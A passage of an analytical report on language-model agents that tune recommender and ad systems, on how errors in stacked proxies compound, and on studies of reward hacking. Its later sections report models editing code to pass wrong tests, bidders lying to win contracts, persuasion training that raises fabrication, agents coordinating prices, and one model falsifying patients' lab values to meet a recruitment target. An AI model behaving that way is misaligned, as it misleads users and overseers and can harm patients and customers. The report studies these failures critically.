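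The agents also run roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten in the human workflow. If all 100 were live tests of changes that did nothing, two or three a week would show a statistically significant gain by chance. The new reward's surface-level gain is about seven standard errors above zero, far too large to be luck. Its YouTube-level gain, which is closer to YouTube's real goal, is about three standard errors above zero, which is less convincing for the best of many attempts. A repeat test on new viewers would settle whether that gain is real, but Wang and colleagues don't mention one.

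Engineers still supply the initial research idea and review the results of the live tests. People also chose the metrics, their order of importance and the guardrail. Other companies divide the work between people and agents differently. *AutoLR* (2026) describes agents that work alone only until they have tested a change offline and packaged it for review. *AgentX* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes agents that also run the A/B tests, and a further layer that revises the agents based on past runs.

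### Does the new reward serve viewers better?

Wang and colleagues claim that their agents found rewards that align better with long-term user satisfaction. The claim depends on a chain of proxies, and they check some links more thoroughly than others:

| Link | What Wang and colleagues report | What they leave undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| From satisfaction to the north-star metrics | The metrics are meant to capture long-term satisfaction | What the metrics are, and whether viewers' own answers agree with them |
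| From the metrics to the offline measure | Candidates that score well offline can go on to live tests | How often an offline gain survived the live test |
| From the offline measure to the reward | The agent scores each new reward | The launched reward's score, and on which measure |
| From the reward to the ranking model | Training minimizes the loss | Most of the reward formula |

They argue mainly that live testing catches bad proxies. Because nobody can observe satisfaction directly, they think an offline score alone should not settle whether a reward is good. The offline agent only nominates candidates, and a reward that scores well offline but fails with viewers goes into the journal as a failure. The argument is strong for the lower three links, because an A/B test measures the whole path from the reward to the north-star metrics at once, so an error anywhere along it should show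 up in the result.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier YouTube experiment with a ranking model that people designed. The model scores a suggestion by its lift, which is the reward expected after a click minus the reward expected if the viewer ignores the suggestions. The second term is subtracted because a viewer who ignores the suggestions may find something better on the home page. When the team left out the subtraction, the metric for watch-page suggestions rose by 0.2%, but the top-line metric for all of YouTube fell by 0.46%. Anyone looking only at the watch page would have approved the change. The agents' refined architecture had a similar but milder result, with a clear gain on the page and no detectable gain for YouTube as a whole.

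The top link is different because a live test uses the north-star metrics without checking them. Wang and colleagues sometimes call these metrics measures of satisfaction and sometimes business metrics, and they also say the agents' rewards target long-term engagement. The factor the agent added is itself a sign of engagement.

### What a satisfaction metric measures

*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) gives some idea of what the undisclosed metrics may contain. In it, YouTube explains that it moved from clicks to watch time in 2012 because people often clicked on videos they didn't want. Views immediately fell by 20%. But people can also regret hours of viewing, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts watch time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five. Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts their ratings, and YouTube holds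 back some real answers to check the predictions.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the agent system, refer readers to a similar metric in Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*. The metric combines predicted survey answers with engagement on a large, unnamed platform where people answer about 2% of surveys. In more than 2 million rated interactions, people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently, so the surveys add information that viewing time misses.

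Christakopoulou and colleagues then changed a recommender's reward by hand. They multiplied engagement by the predicted chance that the person was satisfied, and gave no credit when that chance was below 75%. In a live test lasting over a month, real five-star answers rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Without the cutoff, the new reward reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The test measured how changing the reward affected people's own answers, a link that Wang and colleagues do not establish.

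If YouTube's agents also optimize for predicted answers, the predictor becomes another proxy for them to exploit. The predictor was trained on videos that earlier rewards had selected, and a search through 100 ideas a week will tend to pick some that the predictor overrates. How much this matters depends on how errors at the two levels combine.

### Engagement and what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others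 like it.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility toward political opponents (by 0.24), and it left people feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's own randomized tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. It would therefore have passed a live test with time as the north-star metric, even though it showed people political tweets they said they didn't want.

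Stated preferences have problems too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by each person's stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feeds held fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The team had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included more civil posts from opponents. YouTube also doesn't rely on satisfaction alone. It demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even for viewers who would give them five stars.

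Newer evidence suggests that a single engagement signal can cause much of the harm. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024. Posts from the accounts that users followed broadly matched the users' stated values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts went slightly against them (−0.15). In a repeat study, the mismatch held for Democrats but not for Republicans. Replies may explain part of it, because people often reply to posts they disagree with, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly.

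These results show that a ranking can pass live tests on engagement while going against what people say they want. YouTube's agents now make choices like how much weight to give a signal such as replies. But people, not language models, set the weights in both of these systems, and YouTube uses surveys as well as engagement, so the results don't show that the agents' reward made YouTube worse.

Live tests may also end too soon. Wang and colleagues describe feedback that arrives over days or weeks, and the agent found the retuned reward in two weeks. In the earlier study of occasional visitors, those who became frequent visitors took a median of 14 weeks to do so. A reward that slowly drove people away could look fine for the first two weeks.

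YouTube could test whether the new reward improves real survey answers by running it alongside the old one for several months and comparing the answers, ideally using ones that neither the agents nor the predictor had used. The test would need many viewers because, at a 2% response rate, getting 10,000 answers would take 500,000 surveys.

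## Meta: a language model that reallocates a live recommender's budget

At YouTube, an agent's change has to pass a live test and an engineer's review before launch. Meta has tried a more direct arrangement, in which a language model changes the settings of a working recommender every three days. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and reports results from two large, unnamed social platforms. The model divides a limited resource, such as the number of candidate videos that each retrieval source may contribute, but doesn't rank videos or rewrite code.

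### The three-day cycle

A configuration s lists the setting of every component that the agent controls. In cycle t it produces engagement J_t(s) and costs c_t(s), which must not exceed a budget B. The best configuration is

s_t* = arg max over s of J_t(s), subject to c_t(s) ≤ B

This optimum moves as viewers, videos and other models change, so the agent never finishes. Its task is to keep the total shortfall small over time:

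minimize Σ_t [J_t(s_t*) − J_t(s_t)], subject to c_t(s_t) ≤ B in every cycle

Nobody can calculate the shortfall because s_t* is unknown. An operator can also reverse the problem and look for the lowest cost that keeps engagement at a target level.

In each cycle, ordinary software runs a fixed sequence of steps. It summarizes each component's performance, estimates the effect of the last configuration, and retrieves a memory of the last three cycles, or nine days. The memory holds past statistics, the model's own written assessments, and earlier configurations with their outcomes. The model then proposes an adjustment to each component, with a short reason and a confidence rating. Another program adjusts the proposal to fit the budget, and the result goes live without waiting for approval. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn from results only through this memory. Azhar and colleagues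 chose the three-day cycle and three-cycle memory as sensible defaults and did not tune them.

### Keeping a proposal within the budget

The budget program looks for the allowed configuration closest to the model's proposal, an operation that mathematicians call *projection*. Azhar and colleagues don't specify how they measure closeness. With the usual measure, the sum of squared differences, a proposal p becomes

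s = arg min over s of Σ_i (s_i − p_i)², subject to Σ_i s_i ≤ B

Suppose three sources share a budget of 1,000 candidate videos:

| Source | Current | Proposed | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to past views | 400 | 500 | 460 |
| Popular now | 350 | 420 | 380 |
| New creators | 250 | 200 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1,000 |

The proposal is 120 over budget. Taking 40 from each of the three sources gives a squared distance of 3 × 40² = 4,800, while taking all 120 from one source would give 14,400. The program therefore cuts all three equally. It would not have changed a proposal of 1,000 or less.

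New creators end up with 160 places, although the model proposed 200. If the program had shrunk every source by the same percentage, they would have kept about 179. Both results fit the budget, but neither calculation accounts for which videos people would miss, so the closest allowed configuration isn't necessarily the best one.

The limit is still much firmer than the shoe shop's written instruction, but it depends on a correct cost estimate. Software can count candidates exactly, but the cost of serving a group of users also depends on how often they open the app, so a busy weekend could push spending over the limit even if the planned spending was within it.

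### Two deployments

The first deployment was on a video service. The agent received data on how many videos each source supplied, how many survived the later ranking stages, and how often they led to engaged views. It moved budget toward the sources that converted best. Its first proposal, based on a single window of statistics, raised watch time slightly but did not significantly change sessions (app visits in which someone views at least one video). In the second round it shifted the budget more aggressively and overcorrected, and the A/B test found no significant effect. After several more cycles it reached an allocation that raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%, at no extra serving cost.

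The agent then set separate allocations for different groups of users. For new users with little viewing history, it favored sources that rely on a video's content and the current context. These users' sessions rose by 0.23%.

In the second deployment, the agent chose how much computing power to use for each group of users from a menu of lighter and heavier treatments. The first round saved millions of dollars a year. The agent then extended the same change to more groups, which raised the total savings by 44%. The test detected no statistically significant change in engagement, though a loss too small to detect remains possible.

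Azhar and colleagues conclude that the agent's decisions improve as it sees their effects. The results fit that explanation, but an agent that tried several reasonable allocations and kept the best would also improve eventually. Azhar and colleagues report no comparison with a memoryless agent or a conventional optimizer. They also give no confidence intervals and don't say how long the A/B tests ran.

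### Whether engagement is the right goal

Like the shoe shop's spending cap, the budget limit works equally well whether the goal is good or bad. Azhar and colleagues let the operator choose the goal, J, and both of their deployments use engagement.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gathers the experience of people from seven large platforms. Many of them had found that items with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on quality. A source full of clickbait could look efficient to CORAL's agent because its videos convert well. The later ranking stages, which the agent doesn't control, might remove some of those videos. Azhar and colleagues report no quality scores or survey answers that would show whether the agent's changes lowered the quality of recommendations.

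Even a careful test on viewers would miss some harms. If the agent cuts the budget for new creators, some of them may stop posting. Viewers in the test's control group then lose those videos too, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the loss. Cunningham and colleagues also report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Typical experiments can't detect such small effects, and an average can hide a larger effect on a minority of users. For example, an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

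### What a before-and-after comparison misses

The agent judges its last configuration by comparing the days before the change with the days after it, and uses an A/B test where one is available. The before-and-after difference has two parts:

J_t(s_t) − J_{t−1}(s_{t−1}) = [J_t(s_t) − J_t(s_{t−1})] + [J_t(s_{t−1}) − J_{t−1}(s_{t−1})]

The first bracket is the effect of the new configuration. The second is the change that would have happened under the old configuration, which may not be zero because CORAL was built for conditions that keep changing. An A/B test removes the second bracket because its control group keeps the old configuration on the same days.

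The second bracket can easily be the larger one. Li and Yu (2024), who worked with YouTube data, write in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* that daily variation in a metric often swamps the effect under study. Suppose a service has 100 sessions each weekday and 110 on Saturdays and Sundays. If the agent changes the configuration on a Friday, average daily sessions rise from 100 in the previous three days to 106.7 in the next three, even if the change did nothing. This 6.7% rise is about 40 times CORAL's final gain. From Monday to Wednesday the average falls back to 100, and the agent may respond by reversing a harmless or useful change.

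A language model has learned about weekends in training, but it would have to correct for their effect to within a small fraction of a percent. Its nine-day memory makes this difficult because three-day windows fall on the same weekdays only once every 21 days, so the memory never contains two that match. Li and Yu note that experimenters commonly run tests for at least a full week to allow for weekly patterns.

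Even with a proper A/B test, the agent can't determine which changes helped, because it changes many sources at once and receives only one overall result.

Mistakes can also accumulate, because each accepted configuration becomes the starting point for the next. *AutoLR* calls this a "KEEP ratchet" in its own offline experiments, in which a series of lucky measurements, each accepted as the new baseline, looks like steady progress. Testing the latest configuration against the original would expose the error.

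### Harms that take longer than nine days

Many effects of a recommender change appear slowly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. It reports that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along an exponential curve, only 7% of it is visible after three days and 19% after nine.

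Sometimes the early effect is even the opposite of the long-term one. Facebook removed some of the quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and showed a gain by three months. An agent that keeps changes that help within days and reverses those that don't would probably have made the wrong choice in both cases.

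The agent could also attribute a problem to the wrong decision. Suppose it gives more budget to a clickbait source on June 1, and people start leaving the app on July 1. By then it has gone through ten more cycles, and its memory holds only the last three. It will look for the cause among recent changes and may undo a good one.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted didn't see them as a widespread problem, and in 200 Netflix tests the decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95% of the time. But CORAL completes more than four cycles in two weeks. The experts also found reversals more common when a change affects content quality or relevance, as a shift between video sources may.

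A longer memory would help the agent connect a late harm with an early decision, but only if someone keeps measuring. Meta could leave a small group of users on the original allocation for a year. Comparing them with other users would show whether the agent's changes had helped overall, but not which changes had done harm.

### Agents with narrower powers

Kuaishou gives its agent less freedom. *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the company's shopping service that leaves the ranking model unchanged and adjusts only the rules applied afterward, such as limits on repetition. One language model inspects recommendations from a shopper's point of view and reports problems, and a second diagnoses their causes. In one case, the first model found three nearly identical massagers that the existing rule had missed because the catalog listed them under different categories.

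The system can then choose only from four types of action, each with fixed limits. For example, it can move a similarity threshold by at most 0.15 per update. It cannot write serving code or alter the ranking model's objective. Each candidate has to fix the reported cases, pass a replay of past traffic, get a person's approval and succeed in a live test. If a candidate breaks a guardrail during the live test, the system rolls it back. Yang and colleagues describe the design as "trading expressive power for auditability". A reviewer can understand a threshold change much more easily than a new ranking formula.

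In a one-month A/B test, SR-Agent raised orders by 0.71%, browsing depth by 0.34% and the number of product categories people clicked on by 0.48%. The test compared the whole system with the old hand-set rules, so it doesn't show how much larger the gains might have been without the restrictions.

*AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets its agents adjust a wider range of settings on Google Discover, a personalized content feed. Five agents based on Gemini propose, criticize and test the weights and thresholds used at three stages of ranking, and record what they learn. They aim to raise several primary metrics while keeping secondary metrics above set floors and cost below a cap. A person must review each A/B test before it starts.

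| Stage | Engagement metric 1 | Engagement metric 2 | Diversity metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early filtering | +0.75% | +0.90% | +0.48% |
| Main ranking | +0.62% | +0.19% | +0.06% |
| Final adjustments | +0.21% | +0.29% | +3.43% |

The critic seems to matter. At the early filtering stage, a single agent without one raised the two engagement metrics by only 0.29% and 0.26%.

The floors address a weakness in CORAL's setup, because they can stop an agent from raising engagement by reducing, say, variety. Software can enforce CORAL's budget by counting candidates before a configuration goes live, but a floor on diversity or retention depends on how people respond, so the agents need a live test to find out whether a proposal meets it. AgenticRecTune's memory also lasts longer than nine days, which helps its agents avoid repeating failed settings, but it wouldn't reveal harms that appear after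 each test has ended.

### Replacing the human supervisor

A person currently supervises CORAL by monitoring its decisions and their effects. As confidence in the agent grows, Azhar and colleagues plan to gradually replace this supervision with automated guardrails: feasibility checks, limits on the size of changes, and safety constraints. They don't say what the safety constraints would measure or how much evidence would justify removing the person.

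The first two guardrails can catch an impossible or reckless change, but an agent with a harmful goal can make a series of small changes that stay within the budget. If the rules let the agent cut a source by 10% each cycle, the source would have 35% of its budget left after a month. A limit on the total change would prevent this. But to stop a gradual move toward clickbait, someone would have to define clickbait, measure it and decide how much is too much.

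Other companies have kept people in charge of these decisions. *MLE Agents* (Raj, 2026) describes search-ranking agents for which engineers still design the objective, set the direction of the search and review the final model. The best model raised search volume by 0.23%. Human approval also doesn't have to slow the work down much. SR-Agent's full loop, including reviewers' time, takes three to five days, compared with two to three weeks when people did everything.

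## How proxy errors combine across two layers

When one AI system directs another, the agent works toward a proxy for what its principal wants, and the downstream optimizer works toward a proxy for what the agent ordered. In a simple model, how much the second proxy can worsen the outcome depends heavily on how the two proxies' errors are related.

### The simplest model

Suppose the shoe shop's platform can show an ad to any one of n people. Each person has three scores:

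- V, the true value to the shop of showing that person the ad;
- A, the agent's proxy, such as the sales the shop would record;
- P, the optimizer's proxy, such as the sales the platform predicts.

Put each score on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that the three are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them). The optimizer picks the person with the highest P. For jointly normal scores, the expected value of V given P is ρ × P, where ρ is the correlation between V and P. The average true value of the chosen person is therefore

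E[V] = ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 1,000 people, m(n) is about 3.24.

If the optimizer ranks people by a single proxy that correlates 0.8 with V, the chosen person's V averages 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.59. With two proxies in series, A correlates 0.8 with V, P correlates 0.8 with A, and the errors that P adds are independent of V and A. The correlation between V and P is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so when the optimizer ranks people by P, the chosen person's V averages 2.07. The chosen person's score on the optimizer's own proxy averages 3.24 in both cases, so the loss cannot be detected from that score.

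| People to choose from | Optimizer's score | True value, one proxy | True value, two proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 2.47 |

A wider search helps in both cases, but it is an inefficient way to make up for a bad proxy. With two proxies, the optimizer would need to choose from about 23,000 people to match what it achieves with one proxy and 1,000 people. YouTube's chain from satisfaction to the ranking model has four links, and the correlation across four links like these would be only 0.41.

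### Errors that cancel and errors that reinforce each other

Multiplying the correlations is only correct if the errors are independent. In general, if A correlates a with V and P correlates b with A, the correlation between V and P is

ρ = ab + r √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the partial correlation between V and P given A. Among people whom the agent's proxy rates equally, r is positive if the optimizer tends to favor those who are worth more to the shop and negative if it tends to favor those who are worth less. With a = b = 0.8, the formula becomes ρ = 0.64 + 0.36r, so the end-to-end correlation can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1.00.

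| r | End-to-end correlation | True value with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 2.66 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.07 |
| −0.5 | 0.46 | 1.49 |
| −1 | 0.28 | 0.91 |

For example, suppose the agent counts sales but ignores the fact that some customers return most of their shoes. If the platform's model underestimates sales to these customers, its error partly corrects the agent's. Once r passes about 0.44, the shop does better with this inaccurate optimizer than with one that follows the agent's proxy exactly. If the platform instead overestimates sales to these customers because they shop often, the shop loses more than it would from either error alone.

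The agent can't use its own metric to tell these cases apart. The chosen person averages 2.59 on A in every row of the table, because A and P always correlate at 0.8. If both correlations are only 0.6, the end-to-end correlation can be as low as −0.28, in which case a wider search lowers the true value while still raising A.

Errors are especially likely to reinforce each other when both layers use the same data. For example, both might credit an ad with sales that would have happened without it. *AdCoEvo* could have a similar problem because its measure of value uses predicted conversions. If the delivery system ranks ads using the same predictions, an overestimate will both attract spending and make that spending look successful. *AdCoEvo* also tracks the cost per conversion, which uses actual counts. If the predicted value rises while actual conversions don't, the predictions are probably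 wrong.

### Picking the luckiest campaign

Random variation adds another error when the agent compares campaigns. Suppose it tests ten ads for a week each. The ads' true sales rates average 100 a week, with a standard deviation of 10, and chance adds an error with the same standard deviation to each week's count. The highest count will average about 122 sales, but that ad's true rate will average only about 111, so chance accounts for about half of its apparent lead over the average ad.

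*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes this effect. Even if each ad's estimate is right on average, the highest estimate is likely to be too high, because an ad is more likely to come top in a week when it was lucky. Among three equally good ads, the apparent winner will look, on average, 0.85 standard errors better than it is.

In the chain model, noise is one more link. Here the counts correlate 0.71 with the true sales rates. If those rates correlate 0.8 with profit, the counts correlate only 0.57 with profit. When the winning ad's sales fall from 122 to 111 in the second week, the agent may also wrongly conclude that people have tired of the ad and replace it. It could avoid this by judging the winner only on new data, or by halving the reported lead before deciding. The fraction of the lead to keep is the variance of the true rates divided by the total variance, which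 is 100/200 in this example.

### When extreme errors are common

Picking the top scorers works in the normal model but can fail when extreme errors are common, as the earlier discussion of Goodhart's law explained. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how complete the failure can be. They split each option's measured score into its true value V and an error X, and consider only options that score above a threshold t. Their result requires the following:

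- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average;
- X is heavy-tailed, so that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would predict (the theorem uses a slightly stronger condition);
- extreme values of V are much rarer than extreme values of X.

As t rises, the average V of the selected options then falls back to the average of all options, so choosing the highest scorers becomes no better than choosing at random.

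The idea behind the proof is that an extreme total usually has a single cause. Suppose the true value V follows a standard normal distribution and the error X exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. Almost every option that scores 100 has an ordinary true value and an enormous error, because a more even split, such as 50 and 50, requires a true value that practically never occurs. The average true value of the selected options falls from about 0.7 at a threshold of 4 to about 0.2 at a threshold of 10 and about 0.02 at a threshold of 100.

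Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result. If the error is independent of V, the probability of extreme errors falls fast enough as their size increases, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

The usual training penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model doesn't remove the problem. Engineers measure this drift by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, some models reach arbitrarily high average scores with almost no drift. A model can do this by very rarely producing an extremely high-scoring output. With the 1/x² error above, a model that puts 1% of its probability on errors above 100 raises its average score by about 2, at a KL divergence of 0.036. If it instead puts 0.01% on errors above 10,000, it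 gains the same amount at a divergence of 0.0008. If the error had an exponential tail, the same two changes would each raise the average by about 1, at divergences of 0.94 and 1.00, so using more extreme outputs would not reduce the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. They note that their theorems on selection assume that error and value are independent, which probably isn't true in practice. They also note that a score with an upper limit prevents the catastrophe. Their tests didn't cover the errors of ad platforms, where a few automated accounts could produce thousands of clicks each. The shoe shop could limit that error by counting at most one click per person per day.

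Two layers make heavy-tailed errors more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough rule for power-law errors. If a proxy has correlation ρ with the true goal, selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do more harm than good. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. For a single proxy with a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 75%. For two such proxies in series, it is more than 100%, so any selection could backfire. The rule is crude at such low correlations, but an optimizer that picks one person in 1,000 is selecting a far smaller share than either limit allows.

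### What the order leaves out

A proxy with no random error can also do serious damage if it omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them use up a shared resource.

One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. The figures below follow one possible path under these rules, with each attribute no lower than zero:

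| Ad revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Robot's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first because the system started with too little revenue. Later steps take more and more from the omitted attributes for smaller and smaller gains. The last step raises the objective by 0.14 and lowers true utility by almost 2.

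Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by trading a little of it for more of an attribute in the objective.

A further theorem gives the conditions under which this must be harmful. It assumes that, for any level of utility, the possible states with at least that utility form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can grow forever while utility stays acceptable. Suppose the person would accept any utility of at least u. Among the acceptable states, one scores highest on the robot's objective. From there, the robot can again raise its score by moving resources away from an omitted attribute, provided that attribute can fall far enough. If the robot keeps optimizing, the person's utility must therefore end up below u, however low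 u is.

In practice, the attributes may not compete for the same resource, and a $50 daily budget may run out long before the optimizer reaches an extreme. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that designers should limit optimization itself because nobody can find the turning point in advance.

Each of the two layers can leave out something the shop's owner cares about. The owner may care about profit, returns and reputation. The agent may track only profit and returns, and the ad set accepts only one optimization goal, such as purchases. The platform can add something back through its quality score, but the platform chooses what to add.

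Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can gain from the robot by updating its objective as conditions change. In the example, the designers could switch the objective to diversity and well-being once true utility stops rising. A directing agent could make such changes every week, but only if it can observe the attributes the optimizer is sacrificing.

### Language models that adapt to their scores

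These models assume that the agent's proxy stays fixed, but a language model can also learn to exploit its own proxy without further training. If its prompt contains its earlier attempts and their scores, it can write the next attempt to score higher, regardless of what the score leaves out. This is called in-context reward hacking, a name that *COBALT* (2026) traces to several 2024 papers, two of them by Pan and colleagues. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), gives the example of agents whose social media posts become more toxic as they try to raise engagement.

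The shoe shop's agent runs the same loop when it rewrites an ad after each report. The problem also persists in models newer than those of 2024. *COBALT* gave recent models coding tasks with some incorrect test cases. The models could not change the tests, but they often changed their code to pass the incorrect ones.

Competition can push this adaptation toward lying. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' claims. After a session, a bidder could reflect on the result and rewrite its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after the rewrite, and it told more lies.

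Even before any rewriting, and with no mention of deception in the instructions, each of the six models made at least one false claim in at least 84% of its single-round bids. The client could not check claims or refuse to hire a bidder again, so the simulation lacked much of what deters lying in business.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Tian (2026) had a language model write strategic advice for two agents selling in the same market. The agents used the advice to coordinate their prices. The language model guided other agents as a directing agent does, so a directing agent could also cause harm through systems that each follow its advice faithfully.

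### Training models to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when developers train the model itself for success with an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

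One training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

These are the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%.

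| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

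The trained models invented details even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. One post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

The abstract makes the pattern look more regular than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen. The percentages also obscure how low the starting rates were. The 14.0% rise is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two of those runs the original and trained models both scored 2.54%. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is much larger and appeared in every run.

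The simulated audience is the main limitation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Training still improved win rates, and it still increased populist rhetoric by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by an average of 18%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The harm therefore depends partly on how the experimenters describe the audience.

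El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's sales pitches before and after training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the persuasive gain carried over to humans. The test didn't measure whether the winning pitches were more deceptive, and nobody received a product that failed to match its description. They point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. The shoe shop's customers would do so through returns and bad reviews, often after the agent had read its weekly report.

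### A stronger test of persuasion training

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence that made invented claims easier to identify. A small Qwen model, acting as prosecutor, had three rounds to convince a juror played by a larger Qwen model. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

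When the juror started at a 10% probability, training raised the average change in that probability from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of the two main prosecutor models. It also raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two unrelated tasks, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. The reward didn't distinguish false claims and pressure from logical arguments, and all three were among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror.

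Some of the fabrication wasn't deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing extracted false claims when Wei and colleagues asked them whether the claims were true. Teaching the models to recognize fabrications made them almost perfectly accurate, but they used almost as many misaligned tactics as before. Telling them which tactics were acceptable helped at first, but the effect gradually disappeared with further training.

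Penalizing misaligned tactics in the reward worked better, which fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted attributes. For the smaller model, the penalty reduced these tactics by 57%, or by 72% when the model was also trained on honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini. Models trained with the penalty were less persuasive than those trained without it, and false claims and distortions were harder to remove than coercion. The same Qwen model detected misaligned tactics for the penalty and measured the improvement, so some of the reduction may reflect tactics it no longer detected.

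### Breaking rules to meet a target

An agent may also understand a rule and break it to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an honest agent would miss a performance target. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. The model MiniMax-M2.7 treated these results, without evidence, as possible data entry errors and replaced all 25 with passing values.

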